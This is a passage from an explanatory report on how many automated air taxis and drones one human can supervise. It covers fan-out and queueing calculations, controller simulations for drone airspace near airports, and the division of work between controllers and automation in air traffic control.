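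A certificate can also give a person some independence from an employer. A licensed pilot can refuse an unsafe flight by pointing to duties the regulator imposed, and may lose the licence for agreeing to fly it. A coordinator whose only qualification is company training might find it harder to refuse a manager.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of flight in mind. DroneXL (2025) carried a counter-proposal that would require only one role, a remote pilot in command, to keep accountability clear. It was meant for simple, low-risk flights under human control. A pilot who flies one small drone usually has the authority, information and time to be held responsible for it. The case for holding the company responsible is stronger when one person watches several automated aircraft and another firm runs the link.

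Making the company responsible works only if the regulator can check the company. The FAA would require operators with a certificate to have a training programme and a safety management system, which is a formal process for finding and reducing hazards. Lower-risk operators could fly under a permit, which the FAA could issue quickly and oversee less closely. Their staff would also lack pilot certificates, so the FAA would have fewer ways to check whether a small company had prepared them well.

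Airlines already divide responsibility between the company and individuals. The airline holds the operating certificate, the captain has final authority over the flight, and the dispatcher shares responsibility for planning it. An air taxi company could likewise take responsibility for its software, staffing and lost-link procedures, and hold supervisors responsible only for decisions that pass the test. It would still need to name one person on duty for each flight who can stop a departure or order a diversion without asking a manager. In the example of the broken tug, the vertiport manager had four minutes to find someone at the operator with the authority to act.

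## Setting the number of aircraft per supervisor

Each aircraft added to a supervisor's job leaves less time for the others. Operators still have a strong reason to add aircraft, because spreading one salary over more flights makes each flight cheaper. Boeing counts remote supervision among the savings that would make air taxis affordable. Engineers usually start with a formula from robotics to calculate how many aircraft one person can handle.

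### The fan-out model

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* derives it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again, including time to think.

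Suppose an air taxi can fly alone for 240 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, perhaps because the supervisor has to confirm a new arrival time. While that taxi flies alone, the supervisor has time to serve 12 others. Counting the first taxi as well gives

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 240 ÷ 20 + 1 = 13.

Each aircraft takes 20 seconds of the supervisor's time out of every 260, so 13 aircraft leave no free time, nine keep the supervisor busy about 70% of the time, and two about 15%. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Nine is therefore a more realistic maximum than 13, even if the supervisor has no radio calls to answer or flight plans to review.

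The ceiling is sensitive to the interaction time, and would fall from 13 aircraft to 9 if the interaction took 30 seconds instead of 20. Looking up three facts would use nearly all of the 20 seconds at the 6.2 seconds per fact that Willems and Truitt measured in busy traffic.

Neglect time also changes with conditions. Olsen and Goodrich illustrate this with a simple robot that follows a compass heading until it meets a tree or a rock. The more obstacles there are, the sooner it needs help. Storms and heavy traffic would also make air taxis need help sooner, so a number of aircraft per supervisor that works on a clear morning may be too high by the afternoon.

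Olsen and Goodrich found that people who distrust a robot step in sooner, which shortens the neglect time in practice. They also point out that interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the person has more to remember. The formula treats interaction time as constant, so it tends to overestimate how many robots one person can supervise.

Interaction time is hard to measure because an observer cannot easily tell whether someone is thinking about a robot or daydreaming. It can be estimated indirectly by giving people more robots than they can use and counting how many are working acceptably at any moment. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measure fan-out and the time each robot stays active, then calculate the interaction effort from them. An air taxi company could do the same in a simulator.

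### Waiting for attention

The basic formula assumes that aircraft take turns. In practice, one may have to wait because the supervisor is helping another or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If each air taxi in the example waits 20 seconds for attention, the ceiling falls to 240 ÷ 40 + 1, or 7.

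A wait of that length is plausible. The third column of the table shows the average wait if aircraft need help at random moments and some interactions take longer than others. The figures come from a standard queueing model in which the time before an aircraft needs help averages 240 seconds and an interaction averages 20 seconds, with both times exponentially distributed.

| Aircraft | Time busy, if aircraft take turns | Average wait, if they need help at random | Longest wait, if all need help at once |
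|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 2 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 3 | 23% | 3 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 7 | 54% | 13 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 9 | 69% | 21 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| 13 | 100% | 48 seconds | 4 minutes |

The correction is rough because when one aircraft waits while the supervisor helps another, the formula counts the same seconds as both waiting and interaction. The correction makes more sense for delays when the supervisor hasn't noticed a problem, because the supervisor could have spent that time helping. Cummings and Mitchell meant it as a more cautious upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not as an exact prediction.

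In the experiment, 12 people, mostly military officers or trainees, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack ground targets. Everyone worked two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and the other with 13. The software ranged from a plain table of times to automation that armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

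Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, 63% in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. For example, some participants forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waits, the predicted capacity in the busier session fell by 36% with the most automated software and by up to 67% with the other versions. Automation can shorten an interaction, but a drone still has to wait until someone notices that it needs one.

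One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to spread out the work. Participants who used it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed immediate help. Only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against generalising from so few. Still, a fleet supervisor with a similar planning tool could easily make the same mistake.

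Cummings and Mitchell also cite simulations in which one person controlled anywhere from one to 12 drones, depending on the automation. That range is too wide for a designer to take a number from another system without comparing the operators' tasks in the two systems.

### When many aircraft need help at once

Suppose a storm moves across the city and all 13 air taxis need new instructions at once. The last one waits four minutes while the supervisor deals with the other 12. At 120 knots, it flies eight nautical miles in that time.

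With nine aircraft, the last one waits two minutes and 40 seconds. The supervisor's average load is the same as on a calm day, with 180 seconds of work and 80 seconds free over 260 seconds, but now all the work comes first. A company that checked only whether its supervisors were busy less than 70% of the time would miss this delay.

The storm would probably lengthen each interaction as well. If the supervisor needed a minute to choose a new destination for each taxi, the ninth would wait eight minutes.

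A closed vertiport, a failed data network or a faulty software update could also affect many aircraft together. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and a safety calculation that ignores them can be badly wrong. Suppose each of three aircraft needs urgent help in one minute in every hundred. If the causes are unrelated, all three will need help in the same minute about once in a million minutes. If a tenth of the problems come from storms that affect all three, this will happen about once in a thousand minutes.

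To allow for this, a designer can replace neglect time in the fan-out formula with the longest time an aircraft can safely wait for help:

maximum number = safe wait ÷ interaction time + 1.

If every air taxi can wait 60 seconds, one supervisor can serve four of them in time. If each interaction takes a minute, the number falls to two. Some aircraft can usually wait longer than others, so a display that sorts them by urgency would let one supervisor handle somewhat more.

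Under an m:N arrangement, two supervisors might share 18 aircraft instead of taking nine each, which shortens waits when problems are unrelated. In the queueing model, the average wait falls from 21 seconds to about 10, because one supervisor is often free when the other is busy. But if a storm hits all 18 aircraft, each supervisor still has nine to deal with, and the last aircraft still waits two minutes and 40 seconds. The calculation also leaves out the time a supervisor needs to understand an aircraft that a colleague has been watching.

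Boeing's plan to move other aircraft to a colleague during an emergency has the same limitation. It works when one air taxi has a fault and colleagues can take on more aircraft. If every supervisor already has three aircraft, a colleague who takes over the other two will have five. In a storm, colleagues will probably be busy with their own aircraft.

### Long, quiet shifts

If the number of aircraft is low enough for one supervisor to handle in a storm, the supervisor can have little to do in good weather. In the example, four aircraft would take only 31% of the supervisor's time, and more reliable aircraft would take even less. Military drone crews already work in such conditions. A Predator operator's shift can last 12 hours, most of it spent watching and waiting, according to MIT News.

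*Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) reports a four-hour experiment in which 39 people each supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for targets. The software prompted them to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They worked three at a time in a mock control room and could use their phones, read, eat, browse the internet or talk to one another.

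Software failures spoiled the data from nine people. In the video recordings, the other 30 were distracted 44% of the time, meaning they paid no attention to the vehicles. They spent another 22% of the time watching the screen while doing something else, and 34% fully focused on the task. Most of the distraction came from phones, homework, email and books, and people focused less as the hours passed.

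The required tasks took only 1.9% of the participants' time, but participants spent 11.4% of their time working with the system because they made extra plans and ordered extra searches. Those who had to review a plan every 10 minutes were no busier overall than those who had to every 30 minutes. The more active participants found and destroyed targets faster, but their vehicles tracked them less well because the interruptions delayed the software's assignments. A bored fleet supervisor might similarly interfere with flights that would have gone better without help.

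Distraction did less harm than one might expect. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) report that four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the experiment. The second-best participant scored only 1% below the best by switching regularly between the task and other activities. Participants also tended to respond faster to the system's prompts as the session went on. This doesn't rule out a vigilance decrement, since a prompt is easier to notice than a fault the software has missed.

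Regular checks worked because events happened slowly. One new target appeared each hour, and a vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map. Two air taxis flying head-on, however, could lose separation within a minute and a half of an alert. A supervisor who looked at the screen every five minutes would have to rely on the alert to catch such a conflict, and would take over with a poor understanding of the traffic.

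In a later experiment, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues used chimes to encourage this habit of regular checking (*Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*). Nine students each did two four-hour sessions, one with the chimes and one without. The chimes did not significantly change their scores, perhaps because the students were distracted only 12% of the time in any case. A questionnaire showed that most of them were not prone to boredom.

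Time off task can vary widely from one group to another, as the 44% and 12% figures show. Even the attentive students became less focused in their second session, and several said they had learned how little monitoring the system needed. Supervisors who work hundreds of uneventful shifts would have far more opportunity to learn this.

Neither experiment varied the number of vehicles, so they provide no direct evidence that more aircraft would keep a supervisor attentive. Adding aircraft to relieve boredom would also lengthen the queue in a storm. In the example, nine aircraft would be a reasonable workload on an ordinary day, but a safe wait of 60 seconds allows only four.

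### Proposed and approved ratios

Boeing and Wisk proposed up to three aircraft per supervisor in their 2023 concept, and more as airspace services become more automated. Three aircraft would be well below the ceiling in the example and would keep the supervisor busy 23% of the time, not counting radio calls and reviews of new flight plans. If all three needed help at once, the last would wait 40 seconds, or two minutes if each interaction took a minute.

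In Boeing's concept, the number of aircraft per supervisor depends on fixed routes, accurate flight predictions and agreements with air traffic control that reduce radio calls. Boeing also suggests giving a supervisor fewer aircraft when controllers are issuing headings and altitudes directly. These conditions make sense because they lengthen neglect time or shorten interactions. Boeing says earlier human factors studies support the concept, but it doesn't name them or explain why the limit should be three rather than two or four. Boeing does require proof that supervising several aircraft is at least as safe as existing piloted flights.

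The air taxi industry has little practical experience with one person supervising several aircraft. In the Joby and Reliable Robotics trials, each person on the ground watched only one aircraft.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule for drones, from August 2025, does not set a number of aircraft per supervisor. According to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, the agency would decide case by case whether a company may fly several drones at once. The agency could then account for differences in automation and terrain, but a company designing the supervisor's job could not know in advance what number would be accepted.

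Part 108 would also require operators to report unplanned landings and losses of control or communication. If the reports included exact times, the FAA could see how often several drones in a fleet had problems at the same time, which would be more useful than an average failure rate for limiting the number of aircraft per supervisor.

The rule's right-of-way provisions could also affect the number. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some areas. The FAA reopened public comment on right of way in January 2026. If the final rule made drones give way more often, and coordinators had to check each manoeuvre, each coordinator could oversee fewer drones.

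Some delivery companies already fly drones under air carrier certificates. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) reports seven certificated drone operators, but it gives no ratio of drones to people and no evidence about how many drones one person can supervise. Anyone citing a company's ratio as a precedent should therefore check the conditions of that company's approval and the tests behind it.

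Even a well-tested ratio for delivery drones would be weak evidence that the same ratio would work for aircraft carrying passengers. A drone that can return to base or land somewhere safe by itself may be able to wait ten minutes for a person's help. At 20 seconds per interaction, one supervisor could then serve 31 drones in time. An air taxi that is low on energy and has no free landing pad may be able to wait only two minutes, which would limit the supervisor to seven air taxis.

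## Supervising drones and air taxis near an airport

Near an airport, drones share the low airspace with aircraft that a tower controller directs. Suppose an ambulance helicopter based at the airport gets a call to a road accident five nautical miles away. The crew wants to take off in three minutes and fly straight there at low altitude. Several drones are delivering parcels and inspecting a railway along that route, and someone has to move them out of the helicopter's path. The drones fly under automated services that the controller does not run.

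For the doctoral dissertation *Human Interactions with Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* (Delft University of Technology), Janisch (2026) used three simulations to test whether tower controllers could supervise drones and air taxis near an airport.

### Segregation and separation

The European plan for drones relies on segregation, which divides the airspace so that drones and the controller's aircraft never occupy the same part of it at the same time. Controllers usually use separation, which lets aircraft share airspace as long as they keep a minimum distance. The plan uses segregation partly because small drones do not have to meet aviation certification standards and the flight rules for crewed aircraft do not apply to them.

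Altitude provides most of the separation between drones and crewed aircraft. The drones in Janisch's simulations stay below 120 metres, and most crewed aircraft come that low only near the runway. Ambulance helicopters, which made up 10% of flights at Rotterdam The Hague Airport in 2023, are an important exception. They can leave in any direction and often land near hospitals and motorways, where drones also operate.

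Permanently closing enough airspace to protect every helicopter flight would keep drones out of much of the city. EU rules therefore allow dynamic airspace reconfiguration, in which air traffic control moves the boundary of the drones' airspace as traffic changes. The controller closes an area on a screen, and the UTM system turns the closure into a geofence and sends it to the affected drones. The drones fly around the area, wait or land, and the controller sees their new routes. Once the helicopter has passed, the controller reopens the area.

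Drones on different missions respond differently to the same airspace closure. One carrying blood samples between hospitals can usually take another route, but one inspecting a railway has to stay beside the track and may have to stop or land. A controller who cannot see these limits will have trouble predicting where the drones will go.

### What the U-space rules require

The U-space regulation requires air traffic control to temporarily limit where drones can fly when crewed traffic needs the space, and to notify the drone service providers in good time. The providers pass the restriction on to the drones. Wherever the boundary lies, controllers remain responsible for crewed aircraft and the UTM system remains responsible for drones. Crewed aircraft always have priority, even over a drone on a medical delivery.

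The regulation does not specify who in air traffic control should move the boundary. According to Janisch, it also does not provide for controllers directing individual drones.

The accompanying guidance suggests ten minutes' notice before a change takes effect. At 120 knots, the helicopter in the example would reach the accident two and a half minutes after take-off, or five and a half minutes after the request, so it would have landed before the notice period ended. Ten minutes' notice suits planned changes, such as the start of the morning rush, but changes for an emergency flight need to take effect sooner.

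### Three simulations with controllers

| | Rotterdam, first simulation | Valencia | Rotterdam, second simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 9, of whom 5 worked in towers | 2, licensed but not active | 10, of whom 6 worked in towers |
| Sessions | Eight of 5 minutes | Four traffic samples of 75 minutes | Three of 15 minutes |
| Crewed aircraft | On screen only | 20 to 34, directed by radio | 5, on screen only |
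| Drones | Each due to meet one conflict | 184 to 186 | 20 to 22 |
| Control over drones | Close grid squares | Close larger areas, or tell a drone to orbit, reroute or land | Close squares singly, in groups or along a route, or tell a drone to hold, divert or land |
| Conflict warnings | None | Alert before a drone enters controlled airspace | Squares turn red |
| Losses of separation | 9 | No count given | 17 |

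In the first simulation, controllers worked from home on a radar-like display that showed each drone's route, its priority and how far it could deviate on its remaining battery. The squares were one nautical mile wide in half the sessions and one kilometre wide in the others. Janisch recorded the controllers' clicks, the drones' delays and the distances between aircraft, with 600 metres as the minimum.

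The system was designed for controllers to close the airspace around crewed aircraft and let the software reroute the drones. Most controllers instead used closures to steer individual drones. They closed a square in front of a drone to turn it behind a landing aircraft, much as they would turn an airliner. Some made a drone wait by closing the squares on every side of it. But these geofences applied to every drone, so they also diverted others, sometimes into new conflicts. More than half of the nine losses of separation involved ambulance helicopters.

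Smaller squares required more work on the display and brought drones closer to crewed aircraft on average, without consistently shortening the drones' flights. The controllers asked for a way to tell a single drone to wait.

These controllers had no aircraft of their own to direct, so they had plenty of time to steer drones. The Valencia simulation was more demanding. It was part of AURA, a European project on connecting conventional air traffic management with U-space. AURA defined a new role, the dynamic airspace reconfiguration manager, and proposed that a tower controller could fill it alongside the usual work. Two controllers took turns in the tower position, directing crewed aircraft by radio. They also sorted flight strips, which was meant to draw their eyes from the screen as looking out of a tower window would.

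Janisch observed an active strategy, in which the controller steers individual drones, and a passive strategy, in which the controller closes a larger area and leaves the UTM system to clear it. Both controllers tended to be active when crewed traffic was light and passive when it was heavy, and both said they were more comfortable with the passive strategy. One preferred to close the airspace well before an aircraft arrived, saying it was easy to forget the drones when busy.

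They used the active strategy to correct failures of the passive one. Before a helicopter landed, they would close the area around its landing site. When the UTM system failed to move a drone out of a closed area, the controller rerouted it by hand. They paid no attention to the alert window. The simulation is useful for describing these strategies, but with only two participants it cannot show which is safer.

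### Closing larger areas was safer

The second Rotterdam simulation gave controllers better tools for both strategies. They could close every square along a helicopter's route with one click and give some orders to individual drones. Squares turned red where the software predicted a conflict. The minimum horizontal distance was now 1,000 metres. Half of the participants also had a vertical minimum of 500 feet, but this made no significant difference to safety or drone delays.

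Controllers lost separation 17 times in 30 sessions. This happened on 5 of the 20 helicopter flights, compared with 9 of 60 flights by light aircraft under visual rules and 3 of 70 commercial flights. In the closest encounter, a helicopter and a surveillance drone came within 46 metres horizontally and 19 feet vertically.

Janisch classified seven controllers as active and three as passive. The active controllers had 16 of the losses and the passive ones had one. But two active controllers had none, and the groups are very small. If strategy made no difference, three controllers picked at random from the ten would have had at most one loss between them about one time in twelve. The controllers also chose their own strategies, so the passive ones may have been more cautious to begin with.

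The result also depends partly on the minimum distance used. No official minimum exists between small drones and crewed aircraft. Only 4 of the 17 cases would have counted under the first simulation's 600-metre standard. All four occurred with active controllers, and two involved a helicopter.

The route-planning software probably explains the difference, because it chooses a path that suits the drone. If the controller closes one or two squares, the drone has many ways around them, and some lead back towards the helicopter. A larger closure removes most of those paths, so the controller does not have to guess which one the software will choose.

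In the example, the controller protects the helicopter by closing a strip that extends 1,000 metres on each side of its route. The simulated drones flew at about 24 knots, so a drone in the middle of the strip would need about 81 seconds to leave. If the helicopter takes off in three minutes, the controller has about 100 seconds to close the strip. An active controller would have to spend that time judging whether each drone would pass ahead of a helicopter flying five times as fast.

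However, the closure covers nearly 19 square kilometres, so it would delay some drones that were never going to meet the helicopter and force others to abandon their missions. Controllers in the second Rotterdam simulation were instructed to disturb the drones as little as possible, which probably encouraged the active strategy. One controller said they would have preferred to be passive but steered drones for efficiency.

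Janisch recommends the passive strategy as the standard, with orders to individual drones as a last resort. Controllers may be hard to persuade, because most participants in a related study by Zou and Borst also preferred to control drones actively.

### Why warnings did not prevent the losses

In the conflicts that ended in a loss of separation, controllers had started looking into the problem an average of more than two minutes before the loss. That is much longer than the time available in the head-on air taxi example, so late detection was usually not the cause.

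Janisch attributed seven of the losses to misjudging the distance between aircraft. The display drew a circle around each crewed aircraft to show the minimum distance, but controllers seemed more concerned with whether the flight paths crossed, and a drone can pass much too close to the helicopter without crossing its path. Two more happened while the controller was dealing with another conflict, and one because the controller was unsure when an aircraft would depart. The cause of three others could not be established.

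In the remaining four losses, controllers relied on the warnings and apparently believed they had solved a conflict when they had not. Janisch points out that the tool ignored altitude, which made vertical distance harder to judge. But this cannot fully explain the false reassurance, because all 17 cases also broke the horizontal minimum, and a tool that ignored altitude should still have flagged them. The software may also have missed conflicts because it looked for two aircraft in the same square at the same time, and aircraft in neighbouring squares can be less than 1,000 metres apart.

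The controllers also could not give a drone a new route. They could only hold it, send it to a landing site or make it land at once. Holding works if the drone has not yet reached the helicopter's path, but a drone already in the path would stay there.

Despite the losses, the controllers rated their safety performance highly, another sign that self-ratings are a poor check.

The display could preview how drones would respond to a closure before the controller confirms it, and warn of any predicted breach of the minimum distance, including between squares. Common rules for how drones give way would make their routes easier to predict. Janisch also suggests that the UTM system could receive data on crewed flights and close the airspace itself. That would relieve the controller, but someone would still have to notice if the system missed the helicopter.

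### One controller or two

Nine of the ten controllers in the last simulation thought a separate person should manage the drones' airspace, even though they had no other traffic to control. They opened or closed squares an average of 37 times in 15 minutes, about once every 24 seconds. A tower controller who also has to talk to pilots and watch the runway could not keep up that pace for long.

The two jobs also require different habits. Closing airspace is a form of planning, in which tower controllers usually have little training. Janisch thinks this may explain why so many of them steered drones instead. In experiments cited in the dissertation, Teutsch and colleagues found that a separate airspace manager substantially reduced the tower controller's workload at busy times.

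The drawback of using two controllers is another handover. A single controller who hears the helicopter's request can close the strip immediately, but with two, the tower controller has to pass on the request and wait for confirmation before clearing the take-off. If each message takes 15 seconds, that leaves about 70 of the 100 seconds available in the example, which is still enough.

If a helicopter already in the air changed its destination and was 90 seconds from the nearest drones, the closure would have to begin within nine seconds, because the drones need 81 seconds to clear its route. The tower controller should therefore keep a one-click command that closes the airspace along an aircraft's route. The tower controller and the airspace manager would also need a rule about reopening it. Otherwise, the manager might let the drones back in while the controller was still expecting the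 helicopter to return. The simplest rule is that only the tower controller can reopen airspace closed for an aircraft under their control.

A separate manager could also have very little to do. Rotterdam handles about 100 flights a day in winter, and on a quiet shift the manager would mostly watch drones that the software was directing. Metzger and Parasuraman found that controllers who only watched dense traffic flagged conflicts later, so a second person would not necessarily notice problems sooner.

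A small airport could staff the position at busy times and have the tower controller do both jobs at other times, if the controller has few enough aircraft to manage. It could also reduce the need for sudden closures by following the Valencia controllers' suggestion to open airspace near the runway to drones in off-peak hours and close it again before scheduled traffic picks up. The person on duty could then concentrate on unscheduled flights, such as the helicopter.

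### Air taxis in the control zone

Air taxis may use airports heavily. In *Can Urban Air Mobility Become Reality?*, an overview of research at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Pak, Asmer and colleagues (2023) expect airport shuttles to be the first form of urban air mobility. DLR is also studying what controllers would need to manage drones at airports. The programme of the Innovative Air Mobility Symposium, *Overcoming Challenges and Shaping the Future of Innovative Air Mobility* (2025), includes a DLR talk on an interface between air traffic control and drone operations.

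Pilotless air taxis managed by a UTM system would be hard to fit into Janisch's concept, which covers small drones that can land on the spot. An air taxi at 120 knots would need only about 16 seconds to leave the middle of the helicopter's strip, but it carries passengers and needs a free landing pad. If it is low on energy, a closure between it and the airport could leave it with nowhere to land. Before closing the strip, the controller would need to see which air taxis cannot wait and where else they could land.

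## Keeping real control work in the job

Most of the controllers in Janisch's simulations kept steering drones themselves, even though the software could have rerouted the drones. Some designers want to use this preference by leaving supervisors some of the real control work. Supervisors who make decisions have a reason to look at the traffic, and they practise the thinking they need to take over from the automation.

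A designer could do this in several ways:

- The software controls some flights completely and the person controls the rest.
- The person looks for conflicts and the software resolves them, or the other way round.
- The software proposes a solution and the person decides whether to use it.
- People take turns between a position with active control and one that is mostly monitoring.

### Sharing out the flights

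EUROCONTROL, a European air traffic management organisation, runs a centre in Maastricht that controls high-altitude flights over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. The centre is developing ARGOS, a system in which a computer would handle routine flights and controllers would keep the complicated ones. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* lists reduced stress for controllers as one reason for such automation, and project slides titled *ARGOS* also list a reduction in boring and routine work.

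Most plans for automation divide the tasks within each flight between the human controller and the software. Flight-by-flight allocation instead assigns each flight entirely to one or the other. *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (de Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024) studied how six Maastricht controllers used such a system in a 90-minute simulation, with 15 to 30 flights in their airspace at a time. The software could change a flight's altitude and keep automated flights apart, but it could not turn an aircraft. Coloured labels showed whether the human or the software was the suggested controller for each flight. The suggestions followed a different rule for each participant, based for example on the flight's change in altitude or the sector it entered, and participants could overrule them at any time.

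Only one controller made much effort to follow the suggestions. Another, whose labels suggested keeping every flight, let the software control flights for about four-fifths of the flight time. The controllers tended to keep a flight while it needed attention and hand it over once it was level and clear of other traffic. As a group, they controlled flights by hand for only 23% of the flight time but issued 51% of the instructions.

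That looks like a good division for keeping people engaged, because the controllers made many of the decisions and the software handled the quiet stretches. But the controllers often took a flight back just to send it on a more direct route, which the software could not do, so more capable software would give them fewer reasons to step in. Their workload ratings were not clearly linked to how many flights they had delegated, perhaps because traffic was fairly light and they did not have to talk to pilots.

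One controller delegated nearly everything, then after about an hour began redirecting flights by hand, saying this was to test the automation. The researchers suspected the controller was bored. Controllers who are free to delegate every flight can end up with the monitoring job the scheme was meant to avoid.

### Mixed conflicts

Dividing flights between a person and software creates a new problem, the mixed conflict, which is a conflict between an aircraft controlled by the person and one controlled by the software. The person has not been following the software's aircraft, and the software has no information about what the person plans to do.

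In the Maastricht experiment, controllers had to resolve every mixed conflict themselves. Yet all six said they paid less attention to the automated flights, which they knew they were still responsible for. Only one mixed conflict developed far enough to set off the short-term conflict alert, and it surprised the controller. He had overlooked the automated aircraft in what he called "a sea of blue aircraft" (automated flights were shown in blue).

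Such an alert can come too late for someone who has not been following the flight. In the simulator, it sounds up to two minutes before the predicted loss of separation. An average supervisor in the earlier time budget needed 53.5 seconds to send a command, and controllers at Maastricht are used to waiting up to a minute for an aircraft to respond. Even with the full two minutes' warning, a one-minute wait would leave about six seconds for the turn.

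de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, set out three ways to resolve a mixed conflict. The controller can resolve it, or delegate the second flight so that the software controls both. The software can propose a solution. Or it can steer its own flight around the other one, which saves the controller work but may produce a poor route, because only one of the two aircraft can move.

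It would be better to prevent some mixed conflicts by having the same controller handle flights that are likely to meet. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) tested this with 14 controllers. Each worked the same 25 minutes of traffic over Belgium and Luxembourg twice. In one run, flights were divided by type, and the software took those that changed altitude little and those to and from Amsterdam. In the other, both flights in a pair that was likely to come close went to the same controller, either the human or the software. The human and the software each had roughly half the flights, and the human controllers could not change the division.

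All eight short-term conflict alerts occurred in the run that divided flights by type, each with a different controller. Nine of the 14 controllers preferred the other scheme, two preferred the division by type, and three had no preference.

However, the alerts came mainly from one conflict in the traffic. The software brought Amsterdam arrivals down later than local agreements require, into the path of a westbound flight under human control. The six controllers who had no alert steered around the area in good time. Grouping the flights removed this conflict, but programming the software to follow the local agreement might have done so too. The pairs also came from a simulation run in advance, whereas a working centre would have to predict them as plans changed. *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control* (Verkade, 2026) continues this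 line of work.

Flight allocation must also meet the test for a role. A controller who is responsible for automated flights but has good reason to ignore them lacks the information needed to answer for them. The ARGOS slides anticipate that liability will shift from operators to organisations and producers, which would fit how controllers divided their attention.

### Finding conflicts and resolving them

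A designer could instead treat all flights alike and split the work on each conflict between controller and software. In *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues report a 2015 NASA experiment with eight retired controllers. In one condition, the controllers found conflicts themselves, pressing a key when they spotted one, and then resolved them. In the other, the software found the conflicts, and the radar screen showed no traffic until it found one.

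Controllers who found the conflicts themselves issued a solution within 30 seconds in 59% of cases, compared with 49% when the software found them. This advantage came mostly from the 20-minute runs. Mercer, Gabets and colleagues report in *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?* that the figures for the hour-long runs alone were 53% and 51%. In those runs, controllers took an average of 68 seconds when they found the conflicts themselves and 45 seconds when the software found them, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088). The researchers suggest that the longer manual runs tired the controllers.

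Speed is a doubtful measure here because screen recordings showed that controllers who had been watching the traffic sometimes delayed a solution to fit it into a larger plan. Those who started from a blank screen were more likely to fix each conflict as it appeared. This group answered traffic questions about as accurately as the others but took a second longer, and rated their workload lower in normal traffic (1.7 versus 2.5 on a six-point scale).

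No employer would give supervisors a blank screen, so they would lose less in practice than in the experiment. The results still suggest that when software finds every conflict, people may end up solving them one at a time.

Neither paper tests the reverse arrangement, in which the person finds conflicts and the software resolves them. This would preserve the scanning that builds a picture of the traffic, but it would rely on the person's ability to notice conflicts, which suffers most during a long watch. The software would therefore have to look for conflicts as well and alert the person to any they missed. Delaying the alert would give the person more practice at finding conflicts but leave less time to resolve them.

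### Choosing among proposals

Letting the software propose and the person choose seems to keep the person in charge, but checking each proposal takes time, as in the vertiport closure. De Rooij and colleagues compare this checking to supervising a trainee. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) notes that mathematically optimised routes often seem erratic to controllers, who expect tidy headings and standard flows, and that this reduces their trust.

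In *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025), two Swedish controllers tried a digital assistant in a simulator and then joined a small workshop to discuss it. The assistant requested control of one flight to resolve its conflicts with three others. The controllers saw little value in this, because any of the other aircraft might request a new route in the meantime and they did not know how the assistant would react. They also worried about losing their skills if it handled most conflicts and handed back the hard ones.

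The workshop participants were more interested in a smaller task that they helped design. An aircraft flying from Norway to Poland may have to wait as long as 30 minutes before it can turn onto a direct route that avoids restricted airspace. The assistant would monitor for that moment and alert the controller, who would need about ten seconds to check the route for other traffic. The software would do the monitoring and the person would make the decision, which reverses the usual supervisory arrangement. Because the workshop had so few participants, it is better evidence of what such a task could look like than of how well it would work.

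Jara and Corker (2002), in *Supervisory control*, tested 17 air traffic control specialists in a simulation funded by the FAA and NASA. In the "shared" condition, the specialists monitored traffic with software that predicted conflicts. In the "traded" condition, they did the same while also performing a second task. They had fewer separation violations and a lower workload in the shared condition, but this may be because they had no second task, rather than because they shared control with the software.

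But the labels are misleading, because the specialists monitored with the same kind of software in both conditions, and most or all of the pilots were free to choose their own routes. The experiment mainly shows that a second task interferes with monitoring, as it did for the 747 pilots who missed altitude callouts, so it is weak evidence for giving supervisors more control.

### Software at twice the traffic

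NASA has also simulated highly automated air traffic control, as described in *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, Homola and colleagues, 2011). On each of four afternoons, 12 controllers and three supervisors ran eight simulated sectors for three hours, with traffic on average twice as dense as normal. The software found conflicts and sent most solutions straight to the aircraft. Controllers handled the cases it could not solve within set limits, routed flights around storms and kept arrivals on schedule.

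One sector reached 62 aircraft, although its normal limit was 18. The scripted traffic would have produced 1,450 losses of separation if nobody had acted, but 42 occurred. Late or missed detection by the software contributed to 64% of them, and controllers' errors to 12%. Another 12% involved clashes between the controller's solution and the software's.

The controllers' workload depended on the weather and the arrivals. They called the quiet periods "dull and boring" and the stormy ones "pretty intense". When the researchers asked controllers with little to do whether they wanted any tasks back, they said yes in 17 of 33 replies. In 13 of those 17, they wanted to approve climbs and descents. Controllers with too much to do gave another 13 replies, and in every one they wanted the software to take on more.

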